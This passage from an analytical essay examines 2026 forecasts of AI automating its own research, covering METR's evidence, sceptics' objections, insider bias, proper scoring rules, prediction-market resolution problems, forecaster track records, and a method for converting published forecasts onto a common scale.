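In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months (Patel, 2026). Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

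Patel cites METR's report, but his main argument comes from mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that there was still "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and argues that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly value a solved problem for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company wants a method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. Trying huge numbers of combinations of existing ideas could therefore be very productive.

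His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had already worked with attention, its central component, before a 2017 paper introduced the transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher he knows, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier.

Patel's argument is the best reply to those who think AI's lack of taste will hold it back for long. Its weak point is the compute needed to check ideas. Checking a proof takes little, but testing an idea about training means running an experiment, and a result on a small model may not hold for a large one. The supply of compute therefore limits how fast AI can search through thousands of ideas, and taste matters because researchers use it to decide which experiments to skip. If Patel is right, agents should have done better than the 15% they reached in Owen and Bye's test, but one test can't refute him,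 and companies have since improved on the models it used.

### The sceptics' case

Andrew O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that compute limits the acceleration of research. Engineers who work faster finish and fix their code much sooner, but validating their ideas "still requires cluster time, power, and clean data". He accepts that AI tools are bringing practical gains, but denies that this amounts to "frictionless recursive self-improvement".

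METR's measurement partly undercuts his argument, because it tracks how fast the models improved, which already includes any delays from waiting for chips. If compute limits were as tight as his argument suggests, faster engineers should have made little difference to that figure. But the limit could still lie ahead, and a company that has doubled its pace might never exceed four times its old pace.

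*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but changed his mind. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli thinks faster growth in experiment compute is very likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Dividing METR's main estimate of 1.9x by 1.24 leaves about 1.5x for AI and everything else.

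Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its experiment compute grew that fast. If it did, AI may still have been the reason for buying or reassigning the chips. But a company can shift chips from other uses only once, so an acceleration that depended on such shifts would be harder to sustain than one that came from AI labour alone.

Tadepalli also doubts the large uplifts that staff report. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of them to giving up its best AI. This is consistent with output growing with the square root of headcount. Matching a sevenfold speed-up would then take 49 times as many people, so about 2% of the researchers with AI could match the whole staff without it. He suspects Anthropic's researchers would reject that conclusion.

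OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median estimate was that a researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Under the square-root rule, this implies a speed-up of only 1.3x. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the total uplift at OpenAI must be higher, and Anthropic's internal models may be better. Even so, 1.3x is far below 12x, and part of the gap may come from how the question was worded. Tadepalli points out that someone who says "12 times as productive" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

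His remaining objection to the November forecasts is about what happens after a SAR. METR studied AI research, so its findings can't show whether automating that research would quickly produce AI that beats experts in other fields, where data may be slow to collect. This is a reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but not that the feedback loop will start by then.

Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", which is a serious charge under the rule on expected revisions. Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 is a good test. Anyone who would have moved their dates earlier on hearing that DeepMind's pace had doubled should have moved them later on hearing that it hadn't. The two moves can differ in size, but the second can't be zero. Epoch AI gives a legitimate reason for ignoring some results. Someone who expects late dates because they think benchmarks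 are a poor measure of real progress shouldn't move much in response to either high or low scores.

Tom Davidson's doubts are about increasing returns. METR's findings are a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, according to Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. He splits the loop into three links:

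- **From better AI to more research labour.** This link is much stronger than he had thought, because the labour supplied by AI grew a lot while the capability index rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.
- **From more labour to more effective research.** Here he changed his mind only slightly. A doubled pace counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute, but he finds it more plausible that compute limits progress to several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, which would slow progress if compute stopped growing.
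- **From more research to better AI.** He now thinks this link is a bit stronger, since part of the speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier.

A sceptic can't dismiss the whole report by doubting one link. If AI didn't supply much extra labour and other inputs grew as usual, the faster progress must mean that research produces more progress for the same inputs than people thought, which also strengthens the loop. Tadepalli's explanation, experiment compute, is one of the few that avoid this conclusion. Davidson concludes that "it could still go either way" and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

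His distinction is also relevant to Cotra's warning that the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her warning is conditional on the acceleration compounding, which the second and third links would have to cause.

### Stakes and private evidence

Laboratory staff know things that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to be biased. Many own shares whose value depends on AI succeeding. People who expect powerful AI soon are also more likely to join such a company, so its staff would tend to expect it soon even if their work had taught them nothing.

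A sensible way to weigh an insider's forecast is to ask how likely the person would be to make it even if it were false. If you give full automation by 2028 a 30% chance, and an employee of a leading laboratory tells you it is coming by then, your new probability depends on how often employees would say so in either case. If they would say it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, your probability should rise to 39%. If they would say it only 20% of the time when it is false, it should rise to 66%. The AI Futures Project took roughly this approach in April 2026. Some company researchers whom it respected kept saying, in public and in private, that automated research would come even sooner than the project thought. The project gave this a little weight and noted that many other researchers expected later dates.

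Fast progress attracts investors to Anthropic, but it also brings obligations under the company's own safety policy. The company therefore had a reason not to overestimate when it wrote in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled its pace. When it told prospective shareholders in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, it had an interest in sounding advanced, but also a legal reason to disclose a risk. Readers can consider what the company stood to gain from each document, and give more weight to statements that go against that interest.

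Besides money, forecasters can have a cause or a reputation at stake. The AI Futures Project is campaigning for a pause, which is more urgent if the date is early, and its best-known work has 2027 in the title. Sceptics known for calling AI overhyped are in a similar position. These stakes don't show that anyone's forecast is wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer forecasters who publish their parameters.

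Private evidence is also less decisive than outsiders may imagine. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. METR listed, as far as it could, the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out. Readers can therefore see where the conclusion depends on trust, which they can't do with an anonymous remark from an employee.

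Comparing insiders with outsiders can't easily separate knowledge from bias. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The academics had less access to internal models and less to gain from them, and either could explain the difference. Former employees would be a useful comparison, because they have seen the inside of a company and may have less at stake. The study included only four, and 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part.

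Heavily discounting insiders' forecasts is also risky. Redwood Research expected events to clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027, and Redwood may well turn out to be right. But it also expected AI to speed up research engineering at the leading companies by only about 2x by early 2027. If Cotra's inference of a tenfold uplift is anywhere near correct, the speedup had already far exceeded Redwood's forecast months before that date.

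Counting the reactions of November 2026 as independent opinions is also risky. The AI Futures Project, Patel, Davidson and Cotra all became more inclined to expect rapid progress, and all cited METR's report, but none had independent access to the redacted evidence behind it. Their agreement shows that several thoughtful people found the report persuasive, but if METR's estimate is wrong, they will all have been wrong for the same reason.

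## How such forecasts can be resolved and scored

To find out which of these forecasters was right, someone has to resolve the question, which means deciding whether the event happened. A scoring rule then turns each person's probability and the outcome into a number.

### Two scores that reward honesty

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 (0.4²) if the event happens and 0.36 (0.6²) if it doesn't.

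The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Expressed as a penalty, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A 60% forecast scores 0.51 if the event happens and 0.92 if it doesn't.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that people expect their best score when they state what they believe. Suppose someone believes the probability is q but reports p. Their expected Brier score is

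q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecaster's report, and the first is smallest when p equals q. The expected logarithmic penalty, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also smallest when p equals q.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believes the probability is 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60%, but only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

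The two proper rules differ most on extreme forecasts. If the event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of 0.01% gets almost exactly 1, so the far more confident forecaster gets only a slightly larger penalty. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2, and the penalty for a forecast of 0% is infinite. The logarithmic score is therefore better for testing people who think the loop is almost impossible in the next few years, as long as they can enter numbers below 1%.

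Under either rule, a prize paid only to the winner can remove the incentive to report honestly. Someone who believes the probability is 20% may report 2% or 70% instead, because an unusual forecast improves their chance of coming first in a large field, even though it worsens their expected score.

### What one outcome can show

Suppose three people agree on a definition of the loop and give it probabilities of 8%, 20% and 60% by the end of 2028.

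| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if not | Log penalty if it happens | Log penalty if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 | 2.53 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The ratio of the probabilities two people gave to the outcome measures how strongly it favours one person over the other. If the event happens, it favours a forecast of 60% over one of 8% by 7.5 to 1 (60 / 8), but if it doesn't, it favours the 8% forecast by only 2.3 to 1 (92 / 40). The difference between the two people's logarithmic penalties is the logarithm of this ratio.

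A reader who began by thinking that each of the three numbers was equally likely to be the right one should end up with these beliefs:

| Outcome | 8% was right | 20% was right | 60% was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens by the end of 2028 | 9% | 23% | 68% |
| It doesn't | 43% | 38% | 19% |

If 2028 passes without the event, the forecaster who gave the highest probability still has almost a one-in-five chance of having given the right number, and the reader has learned almost nothing about whether 8% was a better forecast than 20%.

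In a real case, two well-known writers on AI risk recorded probabilities that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano said under 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky over 16%, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. AI reached gold level in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by a little more than 2 to 1. This is again only weak evidence that his view of AI progress was better.

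The AI research loop may supply only one question to score, and it takes many to separate forecasters whose numbers are close. If 20% is the right figure for each event in an independent series, it would take about 42 events for the results to favour someone who always said 20% over someone who always said 8% by 20 to 1. In practice, distinguishing consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes around 100 questions, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

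### Scoring a whole curve

A forecaster who gives a full cumulative curve has answered many questions at once, one for each deadline. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all of them:

CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − O(t)]² dt

Here F(t) is the cumulative probability, as before, and O(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. If a forecaster is certain of a single date, their score is the number of years between that date and the event.

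The same three people might give these curves:

| Forecaster | By end of 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3% | 8% | 14% | 20% | 26% |
| Middle | 8% | 20% | 33% | 44% | 53% |
| Bold | 30% | 60% | 75% | 82% | 86% |

Adding up the Brier scores at the five deadlines gives an approximate CRPS for each possible outcome.

| Forecaster | Event in 2029 | Event in 2031 | No event by end of 2031 |
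|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.93 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Middle | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Bold | 0.56 | 1.70 | 2.42 |

If the event happens in 2029, the bold forecaster scores worst on the question about 2028 but best on the whole curve. Scoring the whole curve is fairer when the exact year of the event hardly matters.

The organiser has to choose the last scoring date in advance. Otherwise, once the event had happened, a forecaster who gave a 25% chance to "never" would be penalised 0.0625 (0.25²) every year, for ever.

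Until the event happens, the organiser can score only the deadlines that have passed. During this time the cautious forecaster always leads, and someone who said 0% has a perfect record. The lead means little, because if 2027 ends without the event, that result favours the cautious forecaster, who gave it a 97% chance, over the bold one, who gave it 70%, by just 1.4 to 1 (97 / 70).

Scoring questions as they resolve can bias the results towards "yes", because a question about whether something will happen by the end of 2030 can resolve "yes" in 2027 but can't resolve "no" until 2030 is over. Suppose ten independent events each have a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and three have happened by the end of 2027. All the questions resolved so far are "yes", so someone who correctly gave each event 50% looks too cautious. Organisers can avoid this by grouping questions by deadline and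 scoring each group only after its deadline has passed.

### Obstacles to resolving a question about the loop

AI companies hold much of the evidence. Sarma and colleagues argue that the leading laboratories are best placed to track how far AI automates their research, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signals would do far worse. But a laboratory may not want to publish such measurements if its rivals don't, and it has a stake in the results.

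Any wording also has edge cases. One market asked about in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* was on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power, which also counted his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". *Mantic Monday* asks whether half an hour stuck in a lift would count. A forecast that "AI does the research without people" has many more edge cases than that market.

Small errors in long-running markets can also persist even when traders notice them, because correcting them may earn less than a savings account. Suppose a trader thinks an event has an 8% chance, but the market price is 11 cents. The trader can buy the opposite contract for 89 cents and expect 92 cents back, a gain of 3.4%. If the contract runs for three years, a savings account that pays 4% a year would earn more. A market that resolves in 2029 also can't help a government that had to decide in 2027 whose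 forecast to trust.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal. By "research intern" it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

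Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. For part of the grading, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether its agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving those tasks out probably made the agents look more capable, since AI tends to do best at work that is easy to check.

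According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI said in November that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A judge would need the same figures for human interns to decide whether the agents perform at an intern's level.

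The announcement probably meets OpenAI's own definition. But in October, FutureSearch (2026) gave only a 43% chance that it met a stricter wording, which required the company to describe the system as "autonomous". The announcement was already public, so most of this uncertainty was about how a judge would interpret "autonomous".

Such uncertainty limits what a score can show. On FutureSearch's estimate, the best forecast from someone who had foreseen the exact text of the announcement a year earlier would have been 43%, with an expected Brier score of 0.245 (0.43 × 0.57). Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

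A question that lists specific tasks leaves less to the judge's interpretation. Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024) asks when AI will do "intern-level" machine-learning engineering, which it defines with a list of tasks. These include turning a paper into a rough working program, comparing two existing algorithms and avoiding testing a model on its own training data. The list doesn't include inventing new algorithms. The agents of 2026 could probably do all of these tasks, but that doesn't necessarily mean they met the "autonomous" wording.

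OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so there is time to write a better question. The question could name an outside evaluator to collect 40 unpublished research problems that each took a skilled person about three days. The answer would be "yes" if the system solved at least half of them with no human message after the first.

### How questions on prediction platforms resolve

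On Manifold, people trade with play money, and whoever writes a question usually resolves it. Metaculus staff review the questions on their site. On both sites, the title of a question about automated research can misrepresent what the question measures.

The simplest questions rely on a company's own report. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, based on a Metaculus question, resolves when OpenAI reports that a model has reached the "High" level for self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. A model at this level helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each of them, working as they did in 2024, had been given a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", is much closer to the feedback loop. It requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at a rate that produces a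 generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

In December 2025 traders gave "High" a 43% chance "before H2 2027". This probably means before the end of 2027, rather than before July 2027 as a literal reading would suggest, because the list began with a 16% chance "before H1 2026" when that half-year was only weeks away.

Companies sometimes report crossing a serious threshold, as OpenAI (2026) did when it disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. But they can also change the thresholds. The community forecast for Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025* was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, which left nothing to report. The same revision affected a question about biological and other weapons. In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) said in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that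 they would have to resolve that question as ambiguous, but Epoch AI's final results list it as "yes".

Companies may also not publish the results needed to resolve a question. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* concerns a research benchmark that OpenAI runs, and resolves as ambiguous if no 2026 results appear. Its prices are therefore conditional on publication. If OpenAI is more likely to publish good results than bad ones, traders should expect a higher score than they would if publication were certain.

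Other questions rely on judges. For Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, three judges will review the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026. They will count a paper as autonomous if an agent did the whole project from a single goal and a person's contribution would fit into fewer than ten short instructions. The market resolves "yes" if ten papers qualify. In March 2026 the price was 11%, and two of the three judges had not been named. The market's creator had bet $1,000 on "no", although he must follow the judges' votes.

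Ten instructions is a clear limit, but a published paper doesn't normally show how many instructions its writers gave, so the judges will have to ask the writers. Published papers are also a poor sample of the research that matters for the loop, because the leading companies keep much of their research secret.

Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* sounds closer to the loop. An AI must find and make three successive changes to itself without human help, each of which improves a benchmark score by at least 5%. Three 5% gains compound to only about 16%, so a small model that improved a little and then stopped could qualify. The criteria require independent verification but don't name a verifier. In March 2026 the price was 50% for the event happening by December 2029 and also 50% for December 2030, which would imply no chance of it happening between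 those dates. The market had very few trades, so nobody had corrected the inconsistency.

A question's threshold can also be too low for its title. Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* stood at 66%. Its first criterion is at least a hundredfold gain in software efficiency within five years, or about 2.5-fold a year. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, algorithms improve threefold, which compounds to 243-fold over five years. The market's other criteria therefore have to distinguish an explosion from ordinary progress, and traders have to guess what the market's creator will accept as "strong evidence".

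### Judging by a panel

A panel can resolve a question that no published number settles. *Long list of AI questions* phrases many of its questions in terms of what a "resolution council" would subjectively judge when the time came. LEAP uses its own members as judges, and the dispute over its scenario question showed how easily people confuse a forecast of the panel's judgement with a forecast of the event.

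Three judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they are wrong because a company has withheld the same evidence from all of them, the majority is no better than a single judge.

Even a 10% error rate makes the verdict much less informative. By the same calculation as for LEAP's verdicts, the most cautious forecaster, who believes 8%, should give a "yes" verdict a probability of 16%, and the boldest, who believes 60%, should give it 58%. A "yes" would then favour the boldest over the most cautious by only 3.5 to 1, instead of the 7.5 to 1 it would if verdicts were always correct.

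A panel that resolves questions about the loop should therefore have access to the companies, as METR's staff did at Anthropic. Its members should have no bets on the result and practise on borderline cases before anyone makes a forecast. Such a panel would be expensive, but one could resolve dozens of questions.

### Scoring people on one another's forecasts

In reciprocal scoring, each team tries to predict the other teams' forecasts instead of the outcome, so the organiser can score them all immediately. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce accurate answers. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice for all of them.

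*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which the method did well on questions with known answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock later proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements on matters that no future event will settle, namely which questions are informative, which explanations are insightful and which policies would reduce a risk.

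For the feedback loop, the method has a serious weakness, because it can reward forecasters for withholding the knowledge that outsiders most need. Suppose an engineer has seen unpublished results and believes the loop has a 60% chance of starting by 2028, but expects everyone else to say 15%. The scoring rule rewards the engineer for saying 15%. If the whole group underestimates AI, the rule also rewards those who share the mistake.

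Newer designs are meant to reward people for contributing new information. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market that ends at a random moment and pays most traders according to how close they came to the last forecast. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and should know the most. An engineer who trades early can gain by moving the price, provided that later traders learn from the move. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes resolving markets using evidence that participants submit and others can inspect, although people who both trade and check evidence may have bad incentives. An engineer who is not allowed to publish results can't submit them to such a market either.

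Reciprocal scoring is therefore most useful among people who have seen the same evidence, such as METR's team and the researchers it interviewed. In a public survey, it mainly measures how well people know the conventional view.

### The record on short-run questions

Forecasters can also build a track record on questions that resolve within a year or two. The largest such test began in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups gave low probabilities to the AI progress that followed.

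| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this is right only if the results are independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and this one surprise probably explains all four results. If so, the evidence is closer to a single ratio of 2 or 4 than to 65.

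The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. On the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may simply have expected faster progress in every technology, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

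Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the program either, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. This result gives little reassurance about the loop, since extending a steady trend can never predict an acceleration.

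LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on its hard problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The size of this miss is less certain than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set contained 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would, by luck, solve five or more about one time in six. The earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones.

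In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Both LEAP questions are about the best result so far, which can only go up. A forecast that is too low can therefore be proven wrong within weeks, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the year ends. As a result, a list of the forecasts proven wrong early will make forecasters look more pessimistic than they are.

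Forecasters who expect powerful AI soon have erred in both directions. Half of the 421 respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
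| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Three members of the AI Futures Project did well in this survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Each did worst on a question where he had expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first year of the scenario *AI 2027* and found that it had also predicted faster progress than occurred.

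### From benchmark errors to the date of the loop

Someone who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks has a reason to move their date for the loop earlier, but how much difference this makes depends on what they think must happen after the benchmarks. Suppose two people both expected AI to take four years to master coding tests, and it took two. One expected automated research to follow a year later, so their total forecast falls from five years to three. The other expected another 15 years of work on judgement and research taste, so theirs falls only from 19 years to 17.

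Benchmarks can also overstate progress. Superforecasters on LEAP expected AI to beat a superforecaster baseline on the benchmark ForecastBench by 2028. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them thought this would mean little. The human baseline dates from 2024, many of the questions favour systems with good access to data, and new AI entries get another chance every two weeks. If each entry had a 1% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent entries would pass.

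In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra graded her own forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she didn't think she should automatically raise her probabilities for extreme events such as full automation of AI research. She had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. For example, AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, but there were no known cases of it organising a wedding.

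This applies to nearly every short-run question, because a question that people can score usually describes a task that developers can train AI to do. The record is therefore good evidence about AI's coding and mathematics, but weaker evidence about its research taste. Forecasts of the pace of progress are a more direct test, and the AI Futures Model's forecasts were also too slow in 2026.

A rough calculation shows how much a benchmark surprise might matter. Suppose the forecaster who gives the loop an 8% chance by the end of 2028 thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is on a fast path, where the loop has a 36% chance, and an 80% chance that it is on a slow path, where the loop has a 1% chance. Several benchmark results then arrive that, together, were three times as likely on the fast path. The forecaster's probability of the fast path should rise from 20% to 43%, and their forecast for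 the loop from 8% to 16%, which is still far below the 60% given by the other forecaster.

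## Putting published forecasts on one scale

Forecasts can be closer together or further apart than their percentages suggest. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) puts Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, at around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at over 50% for an intelligence explosion that gives us AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. These numbers are comparable because both men were discussing the same event on the same day. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days earlier, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows AI down. His forecast is for a more extreme event with a deadline more than a year earlier, so it is further from Erdil's than the difference between 33% and 20% suggests.

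The table adds the main forecasts discussed so far.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Deadline | Condition | Method | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI can do every task | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | Survey | 50% |
| METR's experts | Aug 2025 | Threefold pace for two years | Before 2029 | None | Survey of 8 | 20% |
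| METR's superforecasters | Aug 2025 | Threefold pace for two years | Before 2029 | None | Survey of 10 | 8% |
| LEAP's experts | Nov 2025 | Share of panel choosing "rapid" | End of 2030 | None | Survey | 23% |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined | Dec 2025 | AGI | By 2030 | None | Platforms | 50% |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Parity | End of 2028 | Mostly ignores aggressive slowdowns | Judgement | 30% |
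| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its successor | End of 2028 | None stated | Judgement | 60% or more |
| Substack reply to Clark | 2026 | The same, with near-perfect reliability | End of 2028 | None stated | Judgement | Under 10% |
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2026 | SAR | Before 2029 | As fast as technically feasible | Model | 50% |
| Lifland | Aug 2026 | Automated coder | Jan 2030 | As fast as technically feasible | Model, adjusted | 50% |
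| AI Futures Project authors | Nov 2026 | SAR | In 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Models and judgement | "Likely" |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI able to overthrow the government | Within a year | No slowing down | Judgement | 1 in 3 |
| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | SAR | In 2027 | No slowdown | Judgement | Somewhat under 50% |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | None stated | Judgement | About 20% |
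| Patel | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None stated | Judgement | No number |

The platform figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which cited it when it published its model.

Some of these entries don't show that the forecast exists in more than one version. Patel's introduction gives Erdil's forecast as 20% before 2029, but in the conversation Erdil gave a lower one, "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years, which runs to late 2029. Patel also introduces Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027, but Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration would more likely than not follow. If he meant a 55% chance of automation and a 70% chance that superintelligence would then follow that year, his probability of superintelligence in 2027 would be only 39%.

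The conditions are just as hard to compare. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for a slowdown. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some of the group had explicitly assumed the opposite. Readers therefore can't tell which condition applied to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 and April 2026 forecasts. The project's April 2025 forecast was much clearer. It assumed no large catastrophe (such as a pandemic or nuclear war), no government or self-imposed slowdown and no significant disruption of supply chains. These assumptions are broader than the ones the project made in November 2026, so even the two clear statements don't match.

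### Converting to one question

The target is the unconditional probability that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists before 1 January 2029. Each difference between this question and the published one needs a bridge, an assumption about how the two are related. Most of the bridges below are guesses that no forecaster supplied, so each has a low and a high value, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

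For a difference in definition, the calculation depends on which event is harder. If a SAR would automatically count as the published event, multiply the published probability by the chance that the event brings a SAR with it. If the published event can't happen without a SAR, divide by the chance that a SAR brings the event:

P(SAR) = P(event) × P(SAR if event), when the event is easier

P(SAR) = P(event) / P(event if SAR), when the event is harder

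If a forecast assumes no slowdown, we calculate its low value by assuming a 30% chance of a slowdown that halves the probability of a SAR, so we multiply the forecast by 0.85 (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). For the high value, we assume a 10% chance of a slowdown that cuts the probability by a fifth, so we multiply by 0.98 (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8). If the forecaster states no condition, we don't know whether the forecast already allows for a slowdown, so we multiply by 0.85 for the low value and leave the forecast unchanged for the high value.

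**Kokotajlo's August forecast** has the right event and deadline. It needs only the slowdown bridge, which turns 50% into 43–49%.

**Greenblatt** gave 30% for parity and about 26% for full automation in his post for Redwood Research. A SAR should lie between the two in difficulty, so his probability for it is 22–29% after the slowdown bridge.

**Clark's** forecast is for an AI that builds its successor, which is a lower bar than a SAR because the successor could be mediocre or slow to arrive. The low estimate assumes a 50% chance that such an AI would also be a SAR by the deadline. The high estimate assumes a 95% chance, on the view that Clark meant end-to-end automation of research, and uses 65% for his "60%+". The resulting range is 26–62%.

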